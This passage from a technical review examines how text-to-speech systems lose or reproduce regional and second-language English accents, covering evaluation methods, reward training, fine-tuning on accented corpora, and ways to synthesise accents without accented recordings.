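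The basic version of the test failed because fifteen people who were born and living in Scotland showed no preference for the real pronunciation. The researchers then tried providing a transcript, asking listeners to highlight the parts of words that influenced them, and excluding unreliable participants. With all three changes, listeners chose the real pronunciation 64% of the time, and as few as five listeners were enough for a statistically significant result.

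The researchers excluded only participants who had passed the attention checks but could not identify the accent as Scottish. One answer was "Southern England". This removed 12% to 25% of participants, depending on the version of the test, even though all of them had reported being born and living in Scotland. Where people live is evidently an imperfect guide to whether they know an accent.

Highlighting increased the average time from about 18 minutes to 31, so it may be worth the extra time mainly for accents with few available listeners. The test used one pair of speakers, and different people took it with and without highlighting, so some of the improvement could be due to chance. The 64% is also low given that one of the two versions had a real Edinburgh accent, so the task remains difficult.

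### When developers optimise the scores

Besides the transcript and DNSMOS filters described earlier, developers can select training data by UTMOS score, one of the filters that *Confidence-based Filtering for Speech Dataset Curation with Generative Speech Enhancement* (2026) compares. The real recordings of Singapore English averaged 2.50 on UTMOS, so a threshold of 3 would probably remove most of them.

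Other developers use the scores as rewards. The model generates several versions of a sentence, software scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring versions more likely. *Voxtral TTS* and *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026) both describe this kind of training with rewards based on WER and speaker similarity. The *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) adds DNSMOS, and *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Speech Diffusion Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses UTMOS as the only reward.

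A common method, which *TokAN* also uses, compares each version with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model generates four versions of "Three cars turned left by the water" for an Indian speaker. Two use the speaker's own pronunciation of "three", which the recogniser transcribes as "tree", and two use an American pronunciation. If the reward is 1 − WER, the faithful versions get 6/7, or about 0.86, and the American ones get 1. The average is 0.93 and the standard deviation is 0.07, so the advantages are −1 for the faithful versions and +1 for the American ones. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a single misheard word as much influence as a much larger difference would have. A speaker similarity reward could offset some of this, because the network that computes it also responds to accent.

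No published experiment appears to have trained a text-to-speech model with these rewards and measured its accents before and after. The claim that they weaken accents is therefore an inference, though there is evidence for each step. *TokAN*'s training did push speech towards mainstream accents, but its developers intended this and directly rewarded a high probability of a US or England accent.

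The closest evidence comes from Korean. Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, rewarded a model mainly for speech that a recogniser transcribed correctly. The character error rate fell from 2.9% to 2.2%, but the pitch became nearly monotone. The model's Elo score in a listening test fell from 1150 to 754, which means listeners would prefer the original about 91% of the time. Pitch is part of an accent, so a similar reward could plausibly remove other accent features that don't help the recogniser. Adding speaker similarity to the reward did not solve the problem, and the error rate rose to 43% because the model often failed to stop speaking. Training on a few hundred human preferences worked much better, with an Elo score of 1190.

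Asonitis and colleagues found that combining rewards can prevent this kind of collapse. When they optimised only for SCOREQ, a naturalness predictor, its score rose almost to the maximum, but the score from UTMOS, which they hadn't used in training, fell from 4.51 to 1.26. A reward that combined WER with two other naturalness predictors kept speech quality about the same. But they didn't test accents, and if all the scores in a combination favour mainstream accents, averaging them won't remove the bias.

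### What a sound evaluation needs

An evaluation of accent should take the same precautions as the Scottish and Australian test. It should also include second real recordings and American speakers, which that test lacked. The listeners should be able to name the accent, and giving them a transcript would help them notice differences.

Listeners should be asked about accent and naturalness separately, and the wording of the naturalness question matters. In the study of Japanese speakers, when native English listeners were asked how natural the cleaned-up recordings sounded, they gave Americans 4.28 and Japanese speakers 2.75. When the question was how human the speech sounded, the ratings were 3.95 and 2.89. Japanese listeners, who knew the accent better, answered this second question with ratings of 4.00 and 3.65. Changing both the question and the listeners reduced the gap from 1.53 points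 to 0.35.

Studies need far more speakers of each accent than the one or two that many have used. If accent loss varies between speakers with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, comparing two groups of two speakers gives a margin of error of about 1.2 points, while comparing two groups of 20 reduces it to about 0.4.

Automatic scores can still help if researchers report them separately for each accent, alongside scores for real recordings of the same speakers. Before using a score to measure accent, they should test it on pairs of clips that differ in accent but have the same voice, words and sound quality. If the score doesn't fall when the intended accent disappears, it can't measure accent fidelity, even if it ranks systems well for naturalness.

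## Training on more accented speech

The most direct remedy for a shortage of accented speech is to train on more of it. Kukanov and Chai did this for Singapore English in July 2026. They used recordings from the National Speech Corpus, a Singapore government collection of pairs of people chatting and playing games. They discarded clips in which a speech recogniser tuned to Singlish got more than half the words wrong, a lenient rule that kept 86% of clips. They then selected 56.8 hours of speech from 25 men and 25 women, and fine-tuned Chatterbox and CosyVoice 3 on 60% of it, or about 34 hours.

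The researchers tested both models on 42 other Singaporeans, as well as on unused clips from the original 50 speakers, to check whether the fine-tuned model had learned the accent or only those 50 voices. The naturalness and word error figures below are for the original 50 speakers.

| Speech | UTMOS | WER | Accent similarity, original 50 | Accent similarity, 42 new speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
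| Real recordings | 2.50 | 17.3% | – | – |
| Chatterbox | 3.34 | 11.5% | 0.511 | 0.470 |
| Chatterbox, fine-tuned | 2.75 | 15.4% | 0.638 | 0.562 |
| CosyVoice 3 | 3.33 | 19.2% | 0.577 | 0.521 |
| CosyVoice 3, fine-tuned | 3.24 | 14.7% | 0.604 | 0.549 |

These accent scores compare each clone with the speaker's real recording of the same sentence, so they are lower than the earlier scores for the same models, which compared clones with the reference clip. Chatterbox gained 0.126 on the original speakers and 0.092 on new speakers it had not trained on, so nearly three quarters of the improvement carried over. CosyVoice 3 gained about 0.03 on both groups.

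Kukanov and Chai think CosyVoice 3 had less room to improve because its original training covered a wider range of speech. But they also fine-tuned it with a learning rate one-twentieth of Chatterbox's. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model, so the lower rate could account for part of the difference.

Retraining the language model seems to have produced most of the improvement in accent. Retraining CosyVoice 3's vocoder consistently added static, so developers who want a new accent may not need to retrain the parts of a model that produce sound.

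No Singaporean listeners rated the results in a formal test, and some of the gain may not come from accent. The fine-tuning clips and the test recordings came from the same corpus, with similar microphones and the same casual speech. A model that learned to reproduce those conditions could score closer to the real recordings without sounding more Singaporean. Speaker similarity also rose for the new speakers, from 0.54 to 0.61, but the shared conditions could explain that as well as a better accent could. Fine-tuning another copy of the model on similar conversations in a different accent would help separate the two explanations.

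After fine-tuning, CosyVoice 3 also matched the reference clip slightly less well (0.620, down from 0.637), though it matched the real sentence better. Kukanov and Chai interpret this as a drift towards a generalised Singlish voice. For a speaker with an unusual Singapore accent, fine-tuning could replace one average accent with another.

### Fine-tuning with better labels

Li Xinyuan and colleagues fine-tuned a single model on many accents. They started from XTTS-v2, which takes a token that specifies the language, and replaced that token with one that specifies the accent. They trained three copies on Common Voice: one using the speakers' own accent labels, one using only the clips whose labels agreed with their location network, and one using labels inferred from location alone.

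Fifteen people from each region then rated, from 1 to 5, how closely each voice matched the way locals speak English. The margin of error is about 0.12, or 0.18 for the Filipino ratings.

| Speech | Australian | Filipino | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| XTTS-v2 as released | 2.22 | 2.66 | 3.61 |
| Fine-tuned, inferred labels | 2.81 | 2.52 | 3.37 |
| Fine-tuned, speakers' own labels | 2.92 | 2.77 | 3.41 |
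| Fine-tuned, filtered labels | 3.13 | 2.98 | 3.42 |
| Real recordings | 3.04 | 3.57 | 3.43 |

Fine-tuning clearly improved the Australian accent whichever labels the researchers used. Filtering the labels improved it further, although it cut the Australian speech from 67.5 hours to 34.8. Ratings for the Filipino accent were also higher with filtered labels than with unfiltered ones, but the difference is small compared with the margin of error. Inferred labels did not improve the Filipino accent.

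The researchers suspect that the Australian model scored higher than real Australian speech because Common Voice recordings are often noisy and listeners marked them down for it, not because the model sounded more Australian. Noise probably also explains why Americans preferred the original XTTS-v2 to real American speech.

The strongest competing system in the study was CosyVoice 2, which had no accent-specific training. Instead, the researchers gave it a clip labelled with the accent they wanted. The next table shows listeners' accent ratings for CosyVoice 2, the fine-tuned XTTS-v2 with filtered labels, and AccentBox, which listeners rated only for Irish and US English.

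| Speech | Irish | Indian | Australian | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 2 | 2.09 | 3.01 | 2.95 | 3.70 |
| Fine-tuned XTTS-v2 | 2.63 | 3.04 | 3.13 | 3.42 |
| AccentBox | 3.03 | – | – | 3.63 |
| Real recordings | 3.49 | 3.33 | 3.04 | 3.43 |

CosyVoice 2 did as well on Indian English as a model fine-tuned on 113 hours of that accent, and listeners rated CosyVoice 2's speech as slightly more natural. A developer with a weaker model might therefore gain as much by switching to a better one as by collecting recordings.

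For Irish English, however, CosyVoice 2 scored more than half a point below the fine-tuned model, which had only 0.8 hours of Irish speech from 17 people. Accent-specific training seems to help most where a general model does badly, and even a small amount can help. But the researchers chose CosyVoice 2's clips at random from those with the right accent label, so some of the "Irish" speakers may not have sounded Irish.

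### Separating the accent from the speaker

Zhong, Richmond and colleagues trained AccentBox, the best of the three at Irish accents, in two stages. They first trained the accent encoder described earlier, which reduces a clip's accent to 64 numbers that carry as little information about the speaker as possible. They then trained a speech synthesiser that takes those numbers as input, along with the text and a separate description of the voice.

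During training, one classifier tries to identify the accent from the encoder's output and another tries to identify the speaker. The encoder's loss is:

L = accent error + α × average of (pᵢ − 1/N)²

Here pᵢ is the probability that the second classifier gives to speaker i, N is the number of speakers, and α, set to 10, weights the second term. Suppose there are four speakers, and the classifier gives 97% to one and 1% to each of the others. The squared differences from 25% then average about 0.17, which adds 1.7 to the loss. If the classifier gives every speaker 25%, the penalty is zero. Training therefore favours numbers that don't identify the speaker.

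In the second stage, the numbers that represent the accent go to two parts of the synthesiser. The part that interprets the text can learn from them whether to pronounce the r in "cars", and the part that sets how long each sound lasts can learn the accent's rhythm. When in use, the synthesiser can take the timbre from one person's clip and the accent from another's.

The two-stage design makes good use of imperfect recordings. The encoder was trained on Common Voice, which has many accents but poor sound quality. It never produces audio, so it can't pass the noise on. The synthesiser, which does produce the audio, was trained on the cleaner recordings in LibriTTS-R and VCTK.

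Irish listeners preferred AccentBox's accent 61% of the time over a version with no accent information, and 66% of the time over a version with a simple accent label. When the researchers gave a speaker somebody else's accent, listeners preferred AccentBox to the labelled version in 70% of American comparisons and 62% of Irish ones. These results come from one test speaker per accent.

Irish listeners chose AccentBox as the more natural voice in only 34% of comparisons with the version that had no accent information. Zhong, Richmond and colleagues suspect that VCTK has too little Irish speech, three hours compared with eight of American. They also note that AccentBox tends to sound monotonous when the reference clip does. Even if an encoder can identify an accent that is rare in the synthesiser's training data, the synthesiser still has to learn to produce it.

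### Giving every accent an equal share

Adding accented speech to a large American collection may change little if the model still trains mostly on American clips. Developers can correct for this with balanced sampling, which means choosing clips from rare accents more often. Li Xinyuan and colleagues gave each accent an equal share of every training batch, the group of clips that a model processes in one step.

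Take the eleven accents in their Common Voice data, with 1,040.9 hours in all. Malaysian English has 2.2 hours, so random selection would give it 0.2% of the training. An equal share is one eleventh, or 9.1%. The number of times more often that each Malaysian clip appears is:

(total hours / number of accents) / hours in the accent = (1,040.9 / 11) / 2.2 ≈ 43

The same formula gives 0.22 for the US, so each American clip appears about a fifth as often as before. A Malaysian clip now appears almost 200 times as often as an American one.

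Balanced sampling gives every accent equal weight in the training loss, so improving Malaysian English counts for as much as improving American English. But it adds no new information, because the model trains on the same 2.2 hours of Malaysian speech from 60 people, repeated to the equivalent of 95 hours. The model can lower its loss by memorising those clips, including the speakers' timbre and microphone hum, without learning how another Malaysian would say a new sentence.

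Filtering makes the repetition far worse. The location check left about six minutes of Malaysian speech from ten people, and giving each accent an equal share would repeat it several hundred times as often as random selection would. Balancing by accent leaves the German-accented speech unchanged because its 95.9 hours are already almost exactly an equal share, but all of it comes from three people.

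A model can still generalise after training repeatedly on the same data. Kukanov and Chai trained Chatterbox on the same Singlish data 100 times, until it predicted the training clips almost perfectly, and the accent score still rose for new speakers. However, they had about 40 minutes of training speech from each of 50 people, while Common Voice has two minutes from each of its Malaysian speakers.

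There is little evidence that balanced sampling helps by itself. When Zhong, Richmond and colleagues added it to their accent classifier, accuracy on new speakers stayed at 47%. They later raised accuracy from 50% to 56% by representing the accent with fewer numbers. Li Xinyuan and colleagues did not train a version of their TTS model without balancing, so the effect of balancing on their results is unknown.

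### Adding timbres by voice conversion

When too few speakers of an accent have been recorded, software can change the voices in the existing recordings. Li Xinyuan and colleagues used a method called kNN-VC, which cuts a recording into very short slices, finds the most similar slices in another person's recordings, and builds the new audio from those. The words and timing stay the same, but the timbre becomes the other person's. The researchers converted each accented clip to the voice of a random LibriTTS reader. This gave the model examples of one accent in many timbres, which real recordings seldom provide.

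Voice conversion improved the automatic results. The researchers fitted an accent detector to real recordings and measured its error on the synthetic ones, with lower scores meaning a closer match. The average score across accents was 0.74 with unchanged voices and 0.57 with conversion. For Malaysian English, which had ten speakers, it fell from 0.88 to 0.33. Raising or lowering the pitch of the clips worked just as well for Malaysian English, at 0.32, and takes much less computing.

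Listeners' ratings did not confirm the improvement. Conversion raised the Australian accent rating from 2.90 to 3.13 but lowered the Scottish one from 3.37 to 3.17. With pitch changes, both ratings were almost the same as with conversion. Conversion also slightly lowered the US English rating.

The conversion itself may weaken an accent. Most LibriTTS readers are American, so the slices that replace a Filipino speaker's sounds are usually similar American sounds. When listeners rated real recordings before and after conversion, the Filipino accent score fell from 3.57 to 3.14 and the Australian score from 3.04 to 2.47. Naturalness scores fell by a similar amount, so damaged audio could explain the lower accent scores. Using target voices from the same region would avoid the problem, but these accents lack such voices.

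### New recordings from Africa and India

Some teams have collected the missing speech. For *1000 African Voices*, Ogun, Owodunni and colleagues (2024) paid 747 people in nine countries to use their own devices to record English sentences that included many African names. They gathered 136 hours in 86 accents, about eleven minutes per person, and fine-tuned XTTS on the recordings. Listeners rated the results from 1 to 5. Most listeners were probably African, since the 427 participants came from nine countries and had 60 accents.

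| Speech | Accent | Naturalness | Overall quality | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XTTS as released | 2.31 | 3.31 | 3.92 | 13.8% |
| XTTS, fine-tuned | 4.35 | 4.39 | 3.77 | 19.2% |
| Real recordings, cleaned | 4.49 | 4.55 | 3.75 | – |

The accent rating rose by two points, almost to the level of real speech. This is the largest gain listeners have reported in any of these experiments. The word error rate was higher, possibly because the model learned noise from home recordings, as Ogun and colleagues believe, or because the recogniser has difficulty with African accents. An error rate for the real recordings would have helped decide between these explanations.

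The test was easier than the one for Singapore English. Ogun and colleagues took the test clips from speakers and accents with over 20 minutes of recordings, so the scores apply to the best-covered part of the data. They also gave XTTS the real recording of each test sentence as its reference clip. Both versions had that advantage, so it can't explain the gap between them. In a customer's use, though, the reference clip would contain different words from the sentence being synthesised.

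Starting from an existing model was essential. The researchers also trained a smaller model, VITS, on the African recordings alone. Its accent rating was good, at 4.02, but Whisper got 67% of the words wrong when transcribing its speech. A model that has already learned clear speech from other English recordings needs the new ones mainly for the accent.

The new collection is also unbalanced. Nigeria supplied 100 of the 136 hours, while Zambia supplied just over two minutes from one person. To compensate, Ogun and colleagues repeated the clips of any speaker with less than ten minutes of speech until that speaker had ten. Balancing by speaker avoids the extreme repetition in the Malaysian example, but leaves Zambia with about 0.1% of the data.

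Smaller projects have followed. For *Accent-Aware Text-to-Speech for Nigerian English*, volunteers each read from Nigerian books for one to six hours, and four people corrected the transcripts by hand. Raters judged about 87% of the resulting synthetic clips faithful to the accent and emotion of the reference. The test was informal, with three raters per clip, and it didn't include an existing model for comparison, so it can't show how much the new recordings helped.

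GhanaNLP's *Twi / Ghanaian English TTS (IPA-driven)* started from an American voice trained on LibriTTS-R and continued training it on 164 hours each of Ghanaian English and Twi, a major language of Ghana. The developers offer 12 of the model's 1,555 speaker voices. They ranked voices by how accurately a recogniser could recover the intended sounds, not by how many hours each speaker had recorded.

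A good deal of suitable Indian English speech already exists, some of it in collections made for other languages. *RASMALAI* (Sankar, Lacombe and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these collections into 13,000 hours of speech in 23 Indian languages and English. One of them, IndicTTS, includes 20 hours of studio-recorded English for each of 13 Indian languages, or 260 hours in total. That is twice the labelled Indian speech in Common Voice, and the sound quality is much better.

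IndicTTS has only two speakers per language, 26 people in all, while Common Voice has 1,254 Indian speakers. IndicTTS's studio recordings would suit training a synthesiser, and Common Voice's volunteer recordings would suit training an accent encoder, as in AccentBox. Sankar and colleagues tested their model on Indian languages but did not measure its Indian English accents.

### How much speech an accent needs

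In *Phir Hera Fairy*, Varadhan, Anand and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of adding hours of training speech, though for languages, which are harder to learn than accents. They fine-tuned the English version of F5-TTS on 1, 10 or 100 hours of speech in each of 11 Indian languages. Listeners' average score out of 100 rose from 33.7 with one hour to 61.5 with ten, but only to 64.3 with 100 hours.

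If accents behave similarly, ten hours of good recordings may be enough to adapt a strong model, and further money would be better spent on more speakers. Sixty people reading for ten minutes each could provide those ten hours. That is little speech compared with the tens of thousands of hours in the largest audiobook corpus, and the Irish result suggests that some accents could improve with fewer than ten.

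Besides recording speech, developers have to pay for recruiting speakers, correcting transcripts and finding local listeners to judge the result. Zhong, Richmond and colleagues could afford listening tests for only two accents. Li Xinyuan and colleagues trained on about a dozen accents but found it too expensive to have people rate them all, so they have no ratings of their Malaysian voice from Malaysian listeners.

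Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at speech it used to produce well. In the XTTS-v2 experiment, the rating for US English fell from 3.61 to about 3.4 in all three fine-tuned copies, although noisy training clips may have caused the drop. Varadhan and colleagues expected their model's English to get worse and suggested using the original model for English. They had tried to prevent the loss by mixing equal amounts of English into the training, but this lowered the average score for Indian languages from 73.4 to 66.2.

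Keeping two models works when users choose between English and Hindi. It is less convenient for accents, because a company would need a separate model for each accent and a way to choose one for a customer who grew up in Lagos and lives in Glasgow. Kukanov and Chai did not test whether their Singlish models could still clone Scottish or American voices.

### Whose voice it is

Training on more accented speech means using more people's voices. In 2021, the Scottish voice artist Gayanne Potter made recordings for ReadSpeaker, a Swedish speech technology company. According to the BBC's *'Stop using my voice'*, she understood that they were for accessibility and e-learning software. In May 2025, ScotRail began using a synthetic Scottish announcer called Iona on its trains, and Potter recognised the voice as her own. ReadSpeaker said it had already addressed her concerns with her lawyer. A lawyer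 told the BBC that UK law did not protect a person's voice as such.

ScotRail replaced Iona that December. Claridge (2025) reports in *ScotRail launches new AI announcer* that Potter had not realised her contract allowed the sale of her voice for AI purposes. The new voice has a single Scottish accent, that of Vannessa Sloan, a ScotRail employee who recorded words, sentences and station names in 18 studio sessions.

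Ogun and colleagues avoided part of this problem by paying contributors and getting their consent for speech synthesis specifically. They then published the recordings with each speaker's country, accent, age group and gender, but not their name. They acknowledge that anyone could use the data to clone a contributor's voice. Removing names probably gives the least protection to speakers whose accents are rare in the collection, since acquaintances could easily recognise the only Zambian speaker, for example.

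Blending voices can partly disguise the people who contributed recordings. Ogun and colleagues averaged the speaker embeddings of two or three people with the same gender, country and accent, and made over 200 new voices that still sounded African to listeners. However, the new voices remained fairly similar to those of the original speakers. The method also needs at least two matching speakers, so it can't disguise the Zambian contributor, who has no match.

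### Accents within a label, and accents with no recordings

A synthetic voice can sound like it comes from the right country and still have the wrong accent. Ogun and colleagues asked Nigerians to rate how well synthetic Nigerian voices matched the intended country and, separately, the intended accent. The average rating was 4.24 for country and 3.54 for accent. Hausa listeners gave their own accent 3.93, Yoruba listeners 3.30 and Igbo listeners 2.25. The researchers note that an Igbo voice could sound Yoruba. Very few Igbo listeners took part, so the Igbo rating could be off by more than a point.

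More recordings from Nigeria would not necessarily correct this bias. If most of the added speakers were Yoruba, the model would be even more likely to give an Igbo speaker a Yoruba accent, for the same reason it might otherwise have given them an American one. More specific accent labels would help, but Ogun and colleagues point out that many people in Nigeria and South Africa have a mixture of two accents, so no single label fits them.

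Most accents have no speech collection. The 86 accents in the African data are a small fraction of those on a continent with some 3,000 languages. Even when a collection includes the right accent label, the speakers may come from a different population. *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* points out that an earlier Indian collection, Svarah, includes Nepali-accented English, but from speakers in India. A developer who wanted a voice for listeners in Kathmandu could train on those speakers and hope the accents were close enough. Otherwise, the developer could train on the new dataset's 57 participants, which would make it unsuitable as a test, or pay for new recordings.

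## Producing accents without accented recordings

A developer who can't find or afford recordings of an accent may still have plenty of recordings of the language it comes from. Public datasets contain little French-accented English, for example, but volunteers have recorded hundreds of hours of French for Common Voice. Researchers have found several ways to use such recordings to produce accented English.

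### Accent Vector, step by step

Lertpetchpun and colleagues published Accent Vector in March 2026. It modifies XTTS-v2, whose input includes a token for the language.

To produce Spanish-accented English, the researchers fine-tuned the model on recordings of people from Spain speaking Spanish, with Spanish transcripts, but set the language token to English, so the model learned to link the English token to Spanish vowels, consonants and rhythm. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained a small set of adjustments to them, about 8 million numbers instead of 378 million. Training took eight hours on one graphics processor.

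The accent vector, τ, is the difference between the fine-tuned parameters and the original ones, where θ stands for all the parameters together:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(original)

To use it, the researchers add the difference back to the original model, multiplied by a chosen strength, α:

θ(accented) = θ(original) + α·τ

If fine-tuning changed one parameter from 0.50 to 0.56, the difference is 0.06, and a strength of 0.5 adds half of that to the original value, giving 0.53. A strength of 0 gives the original model, and a strength of 1 gives the fully fine-tuned one. The researchers then supply English text, the English token and a clip of a Spanish speaker, and the model reads the text with a Spanish accent.

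Differences for several accents can be added together, each with its own strength:

θ(mixed) = θ(original) + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …

This could suit a Spaniard who has lived in Britain for years and picked up some of the local accent. Half the difference may not produce half the accent, because a network's output doesn't necessarily change in proportion to its parameters. But when the researchers raised the strength from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, an accent classifier's probability for the intended accent rose steadily for both Hindi and British.

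### What listeners and classifiers heard

The table shows results for six accents and for the original model imitating American speakers. The probabilities come from the classifier. The "before" figure comes from the original model when given a clip of someone speaking the language in question, so it includes any accent the model already copied from the clip.

| Accent | Training speech | UTMOS of training speech | Accent probability, before and after | WER | Listeners who identified it | Naturalness (1 to 5) |
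|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, original model | – | – | – | – | 80% | 3.06 |
| British | 9 hours | 3.92 | 23.3%, 56.7% | 5.5% | 78% | 3.91 |
| Hindi | 27 hours | 2.57 | 2.2%, 24.2% | 10.4% | 78% | 3.15 |
| Mandarin | 126 hours | 2.57 | 27.4%, 33.8% | 34.4% | 71% | 2.31 |
| French | 338 hours | 2.63 | 12.2%, 23.2% | 18.9% | 66% | 3.00 |
| Spanish | 52 hours | 2.79 | 15.5%, 39.7% | 17.3% | 54% | 3.28 |
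| German | 375 hours | 2.93 | 14.3%, 27.4% | 11.0% | 54% | 3.03 |

The researchers trained the British accent on recordings of English people from VCTK, so only the other five accents, which came from other languages, show what is possible without accented English.

Sixteen listeners, all living in the United States, correctly identified each of the five L2 accents in 54% to 78% of samples, compared with the 14% expected from guessing among seven accents. The percentages are all consistent with 65 judgements per accent, which would give each a margin of error of 10 to 12 points. Most of the confusion was between German, French and Spanish, which is understandable because none of the listeners spoke those languages natively.

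Mandarin gained only 6.4 points, partly because it started higher. Lertpetchpun and colleagues also point out that Mandarin uses pitch to distinguish words and has a very different rhythm, which may be hard to impose on a model shaped by English. Whisper's bias towards mainstream accents probably inflates all the L2 error rates, but it is unlikely to account for all of Mandarin's 34.4%. Listeners who recognised the Mandarin accent rated its strength at 3.13 out of 5, against 3.65 from those who recognised the Hindi accent. Yet the Mandarin voice had three times the error rate and the lowest naturalness rating, so some of its speech was probably just unclear.

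The British-accented voice received a higher naturalness rating than the American baseline, 3.91 against 3.06, but the two differed in more than accent. The British version had extra training on clean studio recordings and imitated clips from the same collection, while the American one had no extra training. Cleaner sound could therefore explain much of the gap. When the researchers used the same studio recordings to give Spanish, German and Mandarin speech a British accent, the results scored about 3.5 on UTMOS. Their English with L2 accents, trained on noisier recordings, scored 2.6 to 3.1. This only partly confirms the explanation, because UTMOS may favour English-sounding speech.

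The Spanish and Hindi voices also rated slightly above the American baseline despite their noisy training audio. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points could easily be due to chance with so few ratings. If they are real, the noise may have hidden a larger benefit from the extra training. Audio quality doesn't explain all the differences, however, because the Hindi and Mandarin recordings had the same UTMOS score and the resulting voices' ratings differed by 0.84 points. Fine-tuning another copy of the model on American studio recordings would give a much fairer baseline.

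The only results for mixed accents come from a classifier. When the Spanish and Hindi vectors were each applied at half strength, the probability of a Spanish accent rose from 14.6% to 24.3%, and the probability of a South Asian accent rose from 1.1% to 10.9%. Nobody has tested whether people would hear a believable mixture or a voice that switches between two accents.

### Rewriting the pronunciation by rule

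Unlike Accent Vector, phonological rules can change one sound and leave the rest alone, because they edit the phonemes before the software produces any audio. A program first writes out the American pronunciation of a sentence, then replaces particular sounds. The Spanish rules, for example, turn "think" into "sink" and "big" into "bik".

In their work on L2 accents, Lertpetchpun and colleagues passed the edited phonemes to Kokoro, a small multilingual model with a fixed set of voices, and chose a Spanish or Hindi voice to speak them. In a separate test, 14 listeners identified the Spanish voice's accent only 7% of the time without the rules, mostly thinking the speaker was American, and 76% of the time with them. The Hindi voice sounded Indian to 79% of listeners without the rules. Adding the rules barely changed that figure but raised the perceived strength of the accent from 3.31 to 3.94.

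The chosen voice can also undo the rules. To measure this, Lertpetchpun and colleagues converted American phonemes to British ones, generated the speech, and had software transcribe the phonemes that came out. They then counted how many changes the rules would still have to make:

phoneme shift rate = changes still needed in the output / changes the rules originally made

The rate runs from 0, if every change survived, to 1, if none did. It was 0.63 for a British voice and 0.83 for an American one, so the American voice kept far fewer of the British sounds. Errors in the automatic transcription inflate both figures. Even after all the changes, the classifier gave the American voice a 59% probability of being North American and only 17% of being British.

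### Respelling English in another script

*MacST* (Inoue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids the need for someone to write rules for each new accent by using large language models to respell English words in the script of another language. The word "accent" becomes something like "akusento" in Japanese script and "aegsenteu" in Korean. A multilingual voice from ElevenLabs then reads the respelled text as if it were Japanese or Korean. The ElevenLabs model identifies the language from the script, so the method suits Hindi, Korean, Japanese and Mandarin but not Spanish or French, which share the English alphabet.

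Ten people familiar with each accent rated its strength from 0 to 100. The system's imitation of an American woman's voice with a Hindi accent scored 51.6, compared with 67.7 and 70.7 for two real Hindi speakers. The same voice with a Korean accent scored 77.6, about twice the scores of two real Korean speakers (39.1 and 32.9). It also sounded less natural than the real Korean speakers, and Inoue and colleagues think this is because the accent was too strong.

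The script may cause some of the exaggeration. Korean spelling doesn't allow a word to end in "nt", so the respelled "accent" gains an extra vowel at the end. A Korean who speaks English well may no longer add that vowel, but the synthetic voice pronounces it every time because it is in the script.

### Rebuilding English from another language's sounds

A fourth method starts from recorded English speech instead of text. *A Pilot Study of GSLM-based Simulation of Foreign Accentuation* (Onda, Park and colleagues, 2024) cuts Japanese speech into short slices and groups similar slices into 50, 200 or 1,000 types, called units. It then takes an American's recording, replaces each slice with the nearest Japanese unit, and uses a synthesiser trained on one Japanese speaker to turn the units back into sound. If English has a sound that Japanese lacks, the system has to use the closest Japanese one.

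This version copied the American speaker's timing exactly. *Prosodically Enhanced Foreign Accent Simulation by Discrete Token-based Resynthesis* (Onda, Imoto and colleagues, 2025) added a component that learned from Japanese speech how long each unit should last. Eight Japanese teachers of English compared 40 pairs of clips and generally found the new version closer to real Japanese pronunciation.

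Those clips were unusually clear because the researchers had chosen pairs that Whisper transcribed perfectly. Across all the synthetic speech from the new version with 1,000 units, Whisper's error rate was 87%, compared with 15% for real Japanese speakers reading the same kind of sentence. The accent alone can't explain so large a gap, so most of it must come from damage to the speech.

### What each method controls and needs

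| Method | What it needs | What a user can control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accent Vector | Hours of speech in the first language and a multilingual model | Overall strength, mixture of accents, voice | Can't adjust a single sound |
| Phonological rules | A linguist's description, and a model that accepts phonemes | Each sound separately | Rhythm and melody depend on the available voices |
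| MacST | Language models, a multilingual voice and a language with its own script | The language and the voice | No control over strength |
| Native-speech units | About 110 hours of first-language speech, and an English recording of every sentence | The number of units, which roughly sets the strength | Speech often unintelligible, and all in one voice |

Rules require the fewest resources for an accent that linguists have described well, and they are the only option that lets a developer correct a particular mistake. Accent Vector is better suited to copying a particular person's voice. But it relies on a model that can already handle the first language behind the accent, and XTTS-v2 covers 17 languages, none of them from sub-Saharan Africa. The accents with the fewest English recordings often belong to people whose first languages also have few recordings.

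Claims that a system works without accented recordings need to be checked case by case. Annamdevula and colleagues say that CrossAccent-TTS can adjust an accent without accent-specific training data, but they fine-tuned it on the 27 hours of accented English in L2-ARCTIC before testing it on foreign accents.

### How well a first language predicts an accent

All four methods assume that an L2 accent is largely the sound system of the first language applied to English. Onda and colleagues, who state this most directly, write that people hear a foreign word as a series of sounds from their own language and produce those sounds when they repeat it. They add that learners generally learn English from native speech, without listening to or imitating accented speech.

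They tested the idea on the "th" of "think", using real speakers from the Speech Accent Archive and software that transcribes sounds automatically. The table shows how often an "s" or a "t" replaced the "th". The simulation used 1,000 units.

| First language | Real speakers: "s" | Real speakers: "t" | Simulation: "s" | Simulation: "t" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 9% | 4% | 13% | 6% |
| French | 4% | 11% | 2% | 28% |
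| Spanish | 3% | 10% | 6% | 27% |
| Japanese | 12% | 6% | 8% | 15% |

The simulation got the more common replacement right for three of the four languages, which is good evidence that first-language sounds shape an accent. But it made the French and Spanish replacements more than twice as often as real speakers did. Many of those speakers had learned to pronounce "th", and a model that has processed only their first language can't reproduce that learning.

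The same figures cast doubt on one of the Spanish rules, which always turns this "th" into "s". The real Spanish speakers used "t" about three times as often as "s". Most people in Spain also have the "th" sound in their own language, at the start of *cinco* ("five"), so they don't need to replace it.

The simulation has a similar problem with timing. In Onda and colleagues' recordings, Americans made stressed vowels 1.43 times as long as unstressed ones, while Japanese speakers of English made them 1.18 times as long. The simulation with Japanese timing had a ratio of 1.41, close to the American one. Yet the length of its units varied too little. It was as regular as Japanese itself, while real Japanese speakers of English were closer to the Americans. The researchers compare this regularity to the speech of an absolute beginner who has hardly heard any English.

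### Indian and Nigerian English

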